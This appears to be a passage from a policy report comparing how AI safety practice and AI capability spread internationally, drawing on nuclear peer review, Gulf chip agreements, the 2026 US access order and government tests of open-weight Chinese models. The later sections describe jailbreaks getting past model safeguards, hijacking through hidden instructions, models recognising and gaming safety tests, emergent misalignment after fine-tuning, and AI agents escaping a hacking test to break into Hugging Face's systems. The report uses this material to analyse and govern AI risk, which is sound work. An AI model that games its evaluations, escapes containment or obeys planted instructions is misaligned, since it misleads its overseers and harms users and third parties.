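After Chernobyl, the companies that run nuclear power stations founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its main tool is peer review, in which experienced staff from other operators spend a few weeks at a plant watching people work and then tell the plant's managers what they would do differently. WANO keeps the reports confidential, which makes hosts more willing to be frank but prevents outsiders from judging the results.

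Self-selection is less of a problem here because almost every commercial operator belongs, but that leaves almost no non-members for comparison. Automatic emergency shutdowns per hour of operation fell by more than half worldwide between 1990 and 2010, but equipment and regulation were improving too. Shutdowns also cost operators money, so this safety measure should be among the easiest to improve.

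WANO cannot close a plant or fine its owner. In the United States, a similar institute, founded in 1979, grades plants. Executives hear their plants' grades in front of their counterparts from other companies, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account. Embarrassment and insurance premiums can therefore put some of the same pressure on owners as a formal sanction.

Reviewers can still miss problems outside the scope of their review. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a WANO member when a tsunami flooded the plant's reactors in 2011. Reviews at the time focused more on how staff ran a plant than on whether its design could survive such a flood. After the accident, WANO added design and emergency preparedness to its reviews and decided to visit every plant at least every four years.

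### Adapting nuclear practice to local culture

A reviewer's advice may also fail because it assumes habits that the host country does not share. From the late 1990s to 2014, the United States tried to improve security culture at Russian nuclear sites. Dmitry Kovchegin, a consultant with over 20 years' experience of international nuclear security projects, discusses this effort in a chapter of *Rising to the Challenge* (Roth, Knight-Boyle and colleagues, 2026). He judges that it had limited success because it taught behaviour without first studying the values behind it.

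The chapter relies on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who compared national cultures, initially by surveying IBM employees. Two of his scales matter most here. The first, "power distance", is how far people accept that power is unequal. Where it is high, staff may obey quickly in an emergency but hesitate to tell a superior about a problem. The second, "uncertainty avoidance", is how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity. Where it is low, staff may adapt well to surprises but take shortcuts. In one country, workers who saw a colleague without protective equipment tended to assume there was a good reason.

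Since 2018, WANO and the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency have held forums to help countries examine such habits for themselves. Kovchegin recommends something similar for security and suggests organisations could also hire people whose habits differ from the national norm. A supplier could apply the same idea to stop-work rules. In a steeply hierarchical plant, telling junior staff that they may halt production might achieve little until the director orders them to do it and thanks the first person who does.

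Adapting training to local culture is sensible, but nobody has compared it with ordinary training in a trial. The two countries that Kovchegin contrasts both have good nuclear security, so neither culture prevents it. Boudreau's factories responded very differently despite being in the same country, which suggests that a plant's managers may matter more than the country it is in.

Much nuclear security training includes little hands-on practice. In the same collection, Ali Alkis counts 118 events in 13 months at an international network of training centres, but only 39 practical exercises since the start of 2018. Trainees who have only attended workshops have had little chance to acquire the tacit knowledge the job requires.

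### Return visits, sanctions and authority to stop work

When practices lasted, someone had usually kept visiting. The Indian weavers had no return visits and lost half of what they had learned. In Boudreau's trial, the measured safety gain halved within months of the intensive monitoring, though that drop could be chance. Visits work better when the visitor is independent. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh labour groups warn factory safety risks backsliding into disaster* quotes labour groups as saying that giving factory owners seats on the RMG Sustainability Council has weakened the council.

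A sanction works only while the party facing it still wants something from the party imposing it. Garment suppliers want new orders every season and airlines always want more routes, but India had little leverage over its Rafale suppliers after the last aircraft arrived. A supplier that wanted to enforce safety practice would have the same problem with its buyer after the final delivery, and could keep its leverage by delivering in stages or by making upgrades conditional on inspections.

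Visitors are absent most of the time, so somebody on the site also needs the authority to stop work. At Rana Plaza people had seen the cracks, but the workers could not safely refuse to go in. International Accord's *Factory Inspections to Assess Structural Damage from Bangladesh Earthquake* reaffirmed every worker's right to refuse unsafe work. None of these evaluations recorded how often workers used such a right or what happened to them when they did. Nor has anyone tested the features separately, so it is unclear whether a programme could succeed without one of them.

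Secret military programmes would find most of this hard to copy. An inspector who arrives unannounced and photographs the records does what a spy would do, and Pakistan was already suspicious of American locks. WANO's confidentiality does not solve the problem, because it keeps findings from the public but still lets foreign engineers watch everything. Sanctions are also riskier. A clothing company can move its orders to a safer factory, but a weapons programme may keep running with less help after a supplier withdraws, as the civilian plant in Karachi did after Canada left.

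## What AI access agreements and proposals ask for

A country that buys AI chips will want newer ones within a year or two, which gives the supplier more lasting influence than Canada had after building the Karachi reactor. The United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips, could therefore make continued supply depend on safety practices and keep checking that buyers follow them. Its recent agreements include strict conditions and continuing checks, but nearly all of them concern who can use the chips.

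An AI access agreement gives a country or firm chips, models, services or training on stated conditions. In an arms offset the buyer makes the demands, but because AI chips are scarce, the seller's government often makes them in AI agreements. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), for example, promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, according to a White House statement in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

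### Chips for the Gulf states

The most complete public text is *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued in July 2026 and published in the Federal Register. It lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, import advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, have the same permission. Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, have it only until 6 April 2027. To keep it after that, they must either become American companies or apply again, and the bureau would judge an application partly on their record of compliance.

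The rule also covers some knowledge. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, and the rule lets exporters share some of it with Emiratis at approved organisations without a licence, but does not require them to share it.

The two governments had agreed a broader framework in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a short public summary, mentions a large data centre in Abu Dhabi that meets "robust US security standards" and a working group to monitor progress. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that at the group's first meeting the United States promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The often repeated figure of 500,000 chips a year came from unnamed sources cited by Reuters.

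The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a further commitment by G42, an assurance agreement with Microsoft announced in 2024 that sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and "responsible AI". It also says G42 is piloting a system that tracks every job on its American chips and lets US partners see in real time who is using them. The embassy is promoting the partnership, but Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, has described the tracking system in similar terms. The National (2026) quotes the State Department praising G42's efforts to meet "jointly agreed security and governance requirements".

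Qatar's agreement, summarised in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), is simpler. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's current term for AI.) Through 2028 the United States will authorise up to 100,000 advanced chips for Qatar's national AI company, QAI, and 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The conditions cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

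Saudi Arabia may be getting more know-how, but the evidence is limited. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes "transfer of knowledge" and joint research and development. ARY News' *Saudi Arabia gets access to advanced US AI technology* (2025) also mentions joint research, alongside chips and data centres. When the two governments announced their AI memorandum in November 2025, the White House told Kelley of Nextgov/FCW that it had no further details to give. "Transfer of knowledge" could mean anything from years of working with American engineers who train models to a few places on a course.

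### Packages, country partnerships and defence ventures

The US government also promotes ready-made AI packages to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer hardware, data systems, models, security and applications together. Each group has to describe its cybersecurity measures and normally show that at least 51% of the hardware's value is American. This works like a local-content rule, except that the seller's government sets it instead of the buyer's. Training for local workers is optional. In exceptional cases a local company can supply the models for its own country's package, which would leave more of the skilled work to local people.

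The Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups in November 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The government has little to offer the companies in return for tougher conditions unless such a deal needs an export licence.

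OpenAI negotiates agreements with governments directly. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* sorts these agreements by what they supply. The project in the UAE provides enough chips to train models as well as run them, and G42 wants to train its own eventually. The British project is much smaller, with the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for specific public-sector uses. Other agreements mostly adapt OpenAI's existing software to local needs.

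Defence buyers tend to want more know-how. In November 2025 the American company Anduril and EDGE, a state-owned arms group in Abu Dhabi, announced a joint venture to design and build autonomous systems. The UAE agreed to buy 50 Omen drones, the venture's first product, and Anduril planned an engineering centre in the country. Emirati engineers who work there could learn a lot informally, as the Chinese partners in car ventures did. The July 2026 rule may help, because it removed special American restrictions on supplying the UAE with items for drones and missiles that can fly 300 km or more, though some of these items still need authorisation.

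Canada's offset policy generally requires a winning defence contractor to do business in Canada worth as much as the contract. In 2018 Canada added AI to the fields the policy favours, so a bidder can improve its score by promising AI research or purchases in Canada. Officials count the value of the work, so a contractor could earn the same credit for a poorly tested system as for a carefully tested one.

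| Agreement or rule, and public evidence for it | What the recipient gets | Know-how for local staff | Security and end use | Safety practice | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE chip rule (full text) | Chips | Some sharing allowed, none required | Approved users; controls on diversion | None specified | US export officials |
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement (embassy's summary) | Investment and digital services | None described | Cybersecurity, export controls, data protection | "Responsible AI" standards | Not stated |
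| Qatar chip deal (official summary) | Up to 300,000 chips | None announced | Physical and remote access; customers' identities | None announced | US export officials |
| Saudi AI partnership (official outline and press accounts) | Chips, data centres, AI systems | "Transfer of knowledge", undefined | Protection from adversaries | None reported | Not stated |
| US export packages (full call for proposals) | Hardware, models, applications | Training optional | Cybersecurity; no members from countries of concern | No specific requirement | Commerce Department, at selection |
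| OpenAI's country partnerships (announcements) | Computing power or adapted software | Varies | Varies | OpenAI's own safeguards where it runs the model | Mostly OpenAI |
| EDGE–Anduril venture (announcements) | Drones and a share in making them | Joint design and production | US export controls | None announced | Not stated |
| Canada's offset policy (published policy) | AI work that the contractor proposes | Rewarded if proposed | Set by the main contract | None specified | Canadian officials |

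### Security terms and safety practice

Most of the security terms protect the technology from theft or diversion. Customer checks also prevent some misuse, so they are partly a safety practice. But QAI could meet every condition the Commerce Department has announced without testing a model for dangerous abilities or giving anyone the authority to halt a release.

The gap is smaller than it appears in the table, because American companies will run much of the equipment, including two-thirds of Qatar's chips. A developer that hosts its own model abroad can keep its filters and monitoring in place. A gap is more likely at QAI, which may run other developers' models and would then have to provide its own safety practices.

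Some of the security equipment could also help with safety later. If a system already records every job on a cluster, an inspector could use those records to spot an unannounced training run or to confirm that a developer ran the tests it reported. In the contractor model, C₁₂ would be negative here, because security work makes some safety checks easier.

The April 2027 deadline for G42 shows how much leverage a chip supplier has, because G42 will need American chips for years. The United States chose to make renewal depend on ownership and compliance with export rules, though it could have required an outside review of how G42 tests its models instead.

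### Computing power without lessons in training

The civilian agreements mostly supply computing power and the use of finished models. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, reached a similar conclusion from American officials' speeches and testimony. The officials offer partners control over how an AI system is configured and used but, except in the Gulf, have not suggested that partners will be able to train the largest models in their own countries. This level of access covers the "operate" rung of the capability ladder and part of the "maintain" rung.

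However, chips make training possible even if nobody teaches it. Suppose that QAI puts its 100,000 chips in one cluster, that each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, like an H100 from 2022, and that the cluster achieves 40% of its top speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 15 times what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and QAI's chips would probably be faster than an H100. QAI would still need engineers who can prepare the data, keep 100,000 chips working together and notice early when a training run is going wrong. Much of this skill is tacit, and the announced terms do not oblige any American company to teach it, so Qatar would have to hire people who already have it or learn from its own failed runs.

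The UAE needs less help. In 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. The UAE can use a large cluster to advance its AI capabilities even without a clause on transferring know-how. Spindel's observation that arms offsets most benefit buyers with already advanced industries may therefore also apply to chips.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from November, restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent a lot of computing power to companies based in China and other countries of concern. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting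 requirements.

The American export packages can include open-weight models from foreign developers if an American company handles deployment, further training, security and support. Local staff may learn from that company how to modify a model, but they could also practise on a downloaded one without any agreement, so transfer clauses are not the main way this skill spreads.

The published terms of civilian AI deals mostly do not pass on the ability to train models. It is more plausible that defence deals do, since the EDGE–Anduril venture includes joint design and the Indian draft rules that JSA described would seek source code. Governments may also have promised more in unpublished documents, as the vague Saudi reference to knowledge suggests.

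### The June 2026 access order

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, while its older models remained available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official told Bloomberg the Commerce Department had sent the order.

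Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way round the safeguards meant to stop people using Fable for cyberattacks. The company had seen evidence only of a narrow method that exposed minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It objected that no developer could release a model if one such method justified a recall. The government lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

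Many governments were already trying to depend less on American AI. By January 2026 Chavez had counted nearly 130 government-backed projects in more than 50 countries, up from about 40 in roughly 30 countries in 2024. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed a law to strengthen European cloud and AI services. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bristows, predicted that Brussels would see the order as vindication.

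The order added proof that a supplier's government could stop a service within hours, even for close allies. Customers' contracts gave them little protection. Bristows notes that AI companies' standard terms often treat a government order as an event beyond the provider's control, which excuses the provider, while the customer may still have to pay.

*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop held five days after the order. It reports that the main foreign reaction was alarm at an American "kill switch". The incident had also drawn attention to what such models could do in the wrong hands, but this caused less concern abroad. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would use the American ecosystem where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells alternatives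 to American models, so it has an interest in governments reaching that conclusion.

This order applied to foreign users wherever they were, so a data centre of American chips would not have protected a country from it, but a copy of the model on local computers would have kept running. The order therefore gave governments a reason to want a model's parameters, which are easiest to get by downloading an open-weight model. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's safety review of new models exempts American companies' open-weight models.

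The order is meant as a safety measure, but it could be counterproductive if it moves foreign users to downloaded models. A developer can monitor a model that runs on its own computers and fix a weak filter the same day, but it can do neither for a copy that somebody has downloaded. Those users would have more capability knowledge and less of the developer's safety practice. Canada's embargo had a similar effect at Karachi, where Pakistan learned to make its own reactor fuel. So far the evidence for such a shift is limited to statements by officials and companies. Nobody has shown that governments have spent more on local models because of the order.

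### Access in return for safety commitments

The order also made governments more interested in guaranteed access. At the G7 summit in Évian from 15 to 17 June, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in techpartner.news. The leaders' economic statement does not mention the scheme. In it, the G7 asked finance ministers to study the opportunities and risks of AI, and cyber experts to share more information. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the scheme as access for those who accept American conditions on use and oversight. It is not clear whether any of the conditions would concern safety practice.

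Some researchers have proposed fuller bargains. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI for safety, share its benefits widely, and use their control of the chip supply to stop other states from undermining the rules. The proposal borrows from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection.

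The UAE has already accepted a bargain of this kind. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The same year it set up an independent nuclear regulator, led by a former senior American regulator. The country's first reactor did not start up until 2020, so it had more than ten years to build up its inspectors first. The announced terms of its AI agreements do not include a comparable regulator, although chips were already arriving by May 2026.

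A promise of access is worth less if the supplier might break it. In this invented example, a year's use of a frontier American model is worth 100 units to a country, and an open-weight model is worth 70. If the supplier cuts off the frontier model, the country gets nothing that year. With a probability q that access continues, the most the country will give up in safety commitments is:

100q − 70

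If access is certain, the country will accept commitments with a burden of up to 30 units. A 10% chance of being cut off lowers that limit to 20, and a 20% chance lowers it to 10. The June order made American access look less reliable, so it probably reduced what the United States can ask for in return.

If the country can instead switch to the open-weight model as a backup at no cost, it will accept commitments of up to 30q, which is still 24 with a 20% chance of being cut off. A supplier that wants strong safety commitments may therefore do better if it lets its partners keep alternatives. But Leicht explains that developers have a commercial incentive to make switching expensive, for example by exporting chips designed to run their own models especially well.

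To reduce the risk of dependence, Chavez suggests clearer rules on when the United States may suspend access and rights for partners to move their systems elsewhere. These terms would also help safety, because a partner could report a problem with less fear of losing the service.

The Stanford memo describes further obstacles. For leverage, a country needs something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and it may be able to use that leverage only once. Many governments also worry more about jobs and economic dependence than about catastrophic accidents. A supplier could start with risks that both sides already care about, such as cyberattacks on power grids, though this would leave out the rarer dangers that concern AI developers most.

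### Disguised protectionism and weak verification

Safety conditions can also protect a supplier's business. Al Majalla points out that large companies can afford tests and audits more easily than small ones, so strict rules may keep out new competitors. The 51% content requirement in the American export programme favours American manufacturers. Chavez argues that some importing countries likewise use security as a pretext for sovereignty rules that discriminate against foreign suppliers.

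One way to tell a safety condition from a trade barrier is to ask whether a company could meet the condition by becoming safer. G42 could not meet a requirement for American ownership by improving its testing. American ownership would bring G42 more firmly under American law, which might make enforcement easier, but it would not make the company's staff more careful. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that partners should help set common standards instead of having rules imposed on them. Common standards set this way would make protectionism harder to hide, though partners would have to accept scrutiny of their own companies too.

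Verification is the more serious difficulty, because it would remain even if governments trusted each other's motives. Inspectors can count chips, and a large cluster is hard to hide because it uses so much power. Inspectors can also check that a developer ran a test, but they can't easily tell whether the developer would have delayed a profitable release if the result had been bad. An AI company could complete the paperwork without doing the work it describes, as some of Boudreau's garment factories did.

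An agreement could use better evidence, similar to the signs of safety culture that the IAEA's experts listed. An auditor could ask for records of releases that the developer had delayed, check how long staff took to fix a known weakness, and interview engineers without their managers present. The supplier could deliver chips in yearly batches and withhold the next batch if the developer refused a visit. This would be possible with a civilian company such as QAI, but much harder with the Emirati armed forces, which can import the same chips.

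### Sharing safety methods with rivals

A rival with its own chips and models may refuse inspection, but an accident there could still harm people elsewhere. The case for sharing safety methods with that rival is therefore the same as the case for sharing coded locks was.

The main objection is that sharing safety work can also make a rival's AI more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI systems follow human intentions, but it also turned clumsy text predictors into useful chatbots. A country that had shared it for safety would have improved its rival's products. However, researchers had published the method years before ChatGPT appeared, so one government keeping it secret would have achieved little.

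Some methods are more sensitive because they reveal weaknesses. Explaining exactly how a filter detects requests for help with a cyberattack also shows how to word a request that gets through. Pakistan and the United States had the same problem with advanced weapon locks. Tests for dangerous abilities can also be risky to share, since a detailed test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may contain information useful to a weapons programme.

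*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of safety research and identifies shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements as among the more suitable for cooperation. Developers could also exchange general ideas at little risk, such as a rule that somebody outside the product team must approve each release. Like the 1962 speech about coded locks, sharing such a rule reveals no engineering details, but the rival must still acquire the judgement and authority that make the rule work.

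Even allies disagree about how much access safety work requires. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then dropped the request in October. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, which required access to the model. Conner (2026) wrote that month in *The Many Open Questions* that the American review framework was still unpublished, and that it was unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

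Ding's nuclear cases suggest that rivals should begin with less sensitive work, as American and Russian weapons scientists did for more than two years. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time, so the systems that most need discussing could already be in use before the experts move past the least sensitive subjects.

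## Tests of AI models and surveys of their developers

China's steelworkers spent about three years with Soviet instructors, but a company can download an open-weight AI model and start using it the same day. That should make it easy for capabilities to spread faster than safety practices.

But a lot of safety material comes in files too. Developers publish their safety policies, and researchers publish test sets and training methods. NIST, the US standards agency, offers free guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. Testing can also be cheap. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks in which a model tries to write code that exploits known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran all 41 on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and estimated the usage fees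 at $679.

The institute's first result was far too low. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The staff checked the logs and found that the model had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, mostly affecting how they fed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the average rose to 8.34, though they could not tell which setting had mattered most. A less experienced team might have reported that the model could barely write an exploit. A team that copies the test also needs to know when to distrust its result, which takes the sort of judgement that Collins's physicists learned by visiting a working laboratory.

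### Government tests of ability and safeguards

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests what models can do and what they refuse to do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at hacking. CAISI turned off the American models' outer filters to measure ability and turned them on to measure safeguards.

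GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added published jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around refusals. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to write working attack code with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. It did best against hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to turn an AI agent against its user. None of the publicly available attacks of this kind worked on it.

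One possible reason Z.ai's safeguards differed is that their failures harm different people. A hijacked agent harms the customer, who can switch to another developer, while a dangerous answer about biology mostly harms strangers. Liability theory predicts that a developer will fix the first problem sooner. This explanation is a guess, because CAISI did not ask why the safeguards differed.

Chinese models' safeguards may be improving. In September 2025 NIST published tests in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. GLM-5.2 comes from another company and was tested on different requests, so the two results do not measure a trend. They do show that one Chinese developer's weak record is a poor predictor of another's.

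*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put the hacking ability of the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind that of comparable closed models, whose parameters their developers keep private. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind, but it tested a wider range of subjects.

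The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real company would be harder to attack.

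GLM-5.3 followed in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has reason to present open-weight rivals as dangerous, but their result agrees with what the government testers found in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

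| Model | ExploitBench score | Evidence on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, open-weight (June 2026) | 21% (CAISI) | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten exploit-writing tasks |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July 2026) | 32% (UK AISI and CAISI) | Did not prevent exploit-writing or a simulated attack |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight (August 2026) | 52% (Japan's institute) | Failed 64–100% of the time in Anthropic's tests |
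| GPT-5.5, closed (April 2026) | 41% (CAISI) | American models answered far fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, closed (April 2026) | 57% (CAISI) | Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations |

The scores come from slightly different set-ups. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 38% in CAISI's version of the test and 33% in the Japanese one. That difference is too small to change the overall conclusion that open-weight models have come close to the hacking ability of the leading closed models of a few months earlier, but have much weaker protection against misuse.

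Releasing the parameters causes some of the weakness. Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the trained refusals are in the file people download, and UK AISI notes that anyone who holds the parameters can often undo those refusals easily. An American company that released its parameters would lose the same protections, however good its safety staff were.

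Good test results may also make a model look safer than it is. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a safety test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in actual use. Safety testers in every country have this problem, and it may be worse for a recipient that reuses an old test set.

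### Safety behaviour after distillation or further training

A developer can gain capabilities without access to another model's parameters through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for tougher policy, and it is hard to say how much of any model's ability came from distillation. But distillation does let a developer acquire a supplier's know-how without the supplier's consent and without its safety training.

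Whether a model trained on another model's outputs also acquires its safe behaviour depends partly on how closely the two are related. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the trait, but only if both had started out as the same model. A developer that distils a competitor's model into its own, unrelated one should therefore not expect to inherit such traits by accident. It could deliberately collect the competitor's refusals and train on them, but a developer that wants better code has little reason to ask questions it expects the other model to refuse.

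Distillation can also weaken safety behaviour that a model already has. DeepSeek used its reasoning model, R1, to train a version of Meta's Llama in step-by-step reasoning. Meta had already trained that version to refuse harmful requests. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that the distilled model was less safe than the original Llama.

Ordinary further training carries a similar risk. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that even harmless training data could weaken a model's refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without warning the user. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave almost none. An engineer who tested only the model's coding would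 have missed this.

These studies support the second claim, that safety lags capability, more directly than anything in the offset records, because the training changed both safety and capability in the same model. They also suggest that the loss of safety is avoidable. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), made models much safer by adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, to their further training. A recipient that adapts a model to a local language could do the same. It would need to know about the problem, retest the model after training and be prepared to work on it for another week if the result was bad.

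Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the Japanese tests, the extra training more than doubled the ExploitBench score, from 3.37 to 8.34. The two models were released two months apart, so safety staff would have had to redo their work in that time to keep up.

### What developers publish

Tests of finished models reveal little about the organisations behind them. The broadest recent survey of Chinese developers is by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models released by nine companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) that 31 of the models had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by the day of launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for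 813 of them.

This count may overstate the lack of testing, because a developer may release the same model in ten sizes and test it once, and some companies may have tested in private. The count also starts in 2021, when safety disclosures were rare everywhere. It would be more informative alongside the same count for American companies.

Chinese developers also have to meet regulatory requirements, which are not reflected in counts of voluntary publications. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. Much of the testing under China's rules concerns content the government prohibits, including political content, so passing does not show that a model cannot help with a cyberattack. Still, a company that has to keep a bank of test questions and record the answers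 already has some of the routines it would need to test for more dangerous abilities.

China has institutions that do such testing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses severe risks from AI models for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has its own written framework for managing them. The laboratory is not one of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count, and its work does not oblige any of them to delay a release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a growing number of Chinese organisations that evaluate AI safety, but considers the science of measuring it immature worldwide.

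In a survey of developers, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked whether the model they had released was the same version that had gone through the final round of safety tests. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI all said yes. OpenAI added that it had run its evaluations on an earlier version and then confirmed the automated ones on the final version. That is a reasonable shortcut, but a plain "yes" can leave out such details, so Zhipu and xAI may have done more than OpenAI or less.

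The institute also had outside experts grade the companies. They gave Zhipu an F in July 2025 and a D that December. No company scored above a C+ either time. The institute cautioned that its criteria reward voluntary self-regulation, which is less common in Chinese business, partly because the state already regulates AI.

Incident reports are even harder to compare. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped from it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. In a table of published incidents, OpenAI would look worse than a developer that never ran such a test or one that ran it and did not disclose the result. The incident also shows that a recipient that faithfully copied a leading developer's tests could also copy a weakness in how the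 developer contains them.

### Two lags for one developer

Z.ai is the easiest company in which to compare the spread of capability and safety practice, because governments have tested its models and it has made public promises. In May 2024 the company, then called Zhipu, signed a set of commitments at the AI summit in Seoul, including a promise to publish a safety policy, usually called a framework, by the next summit in February 2025. Anthropic had published the first framework from a leading developer in September 2023. Z.ai had not published one by December 2025.

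May 2025 is a fair starting point for comparing when developers applied their frameworks. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of its danger thresholds. The nearest equivalent at Z.ai came in August 2026, when the company held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

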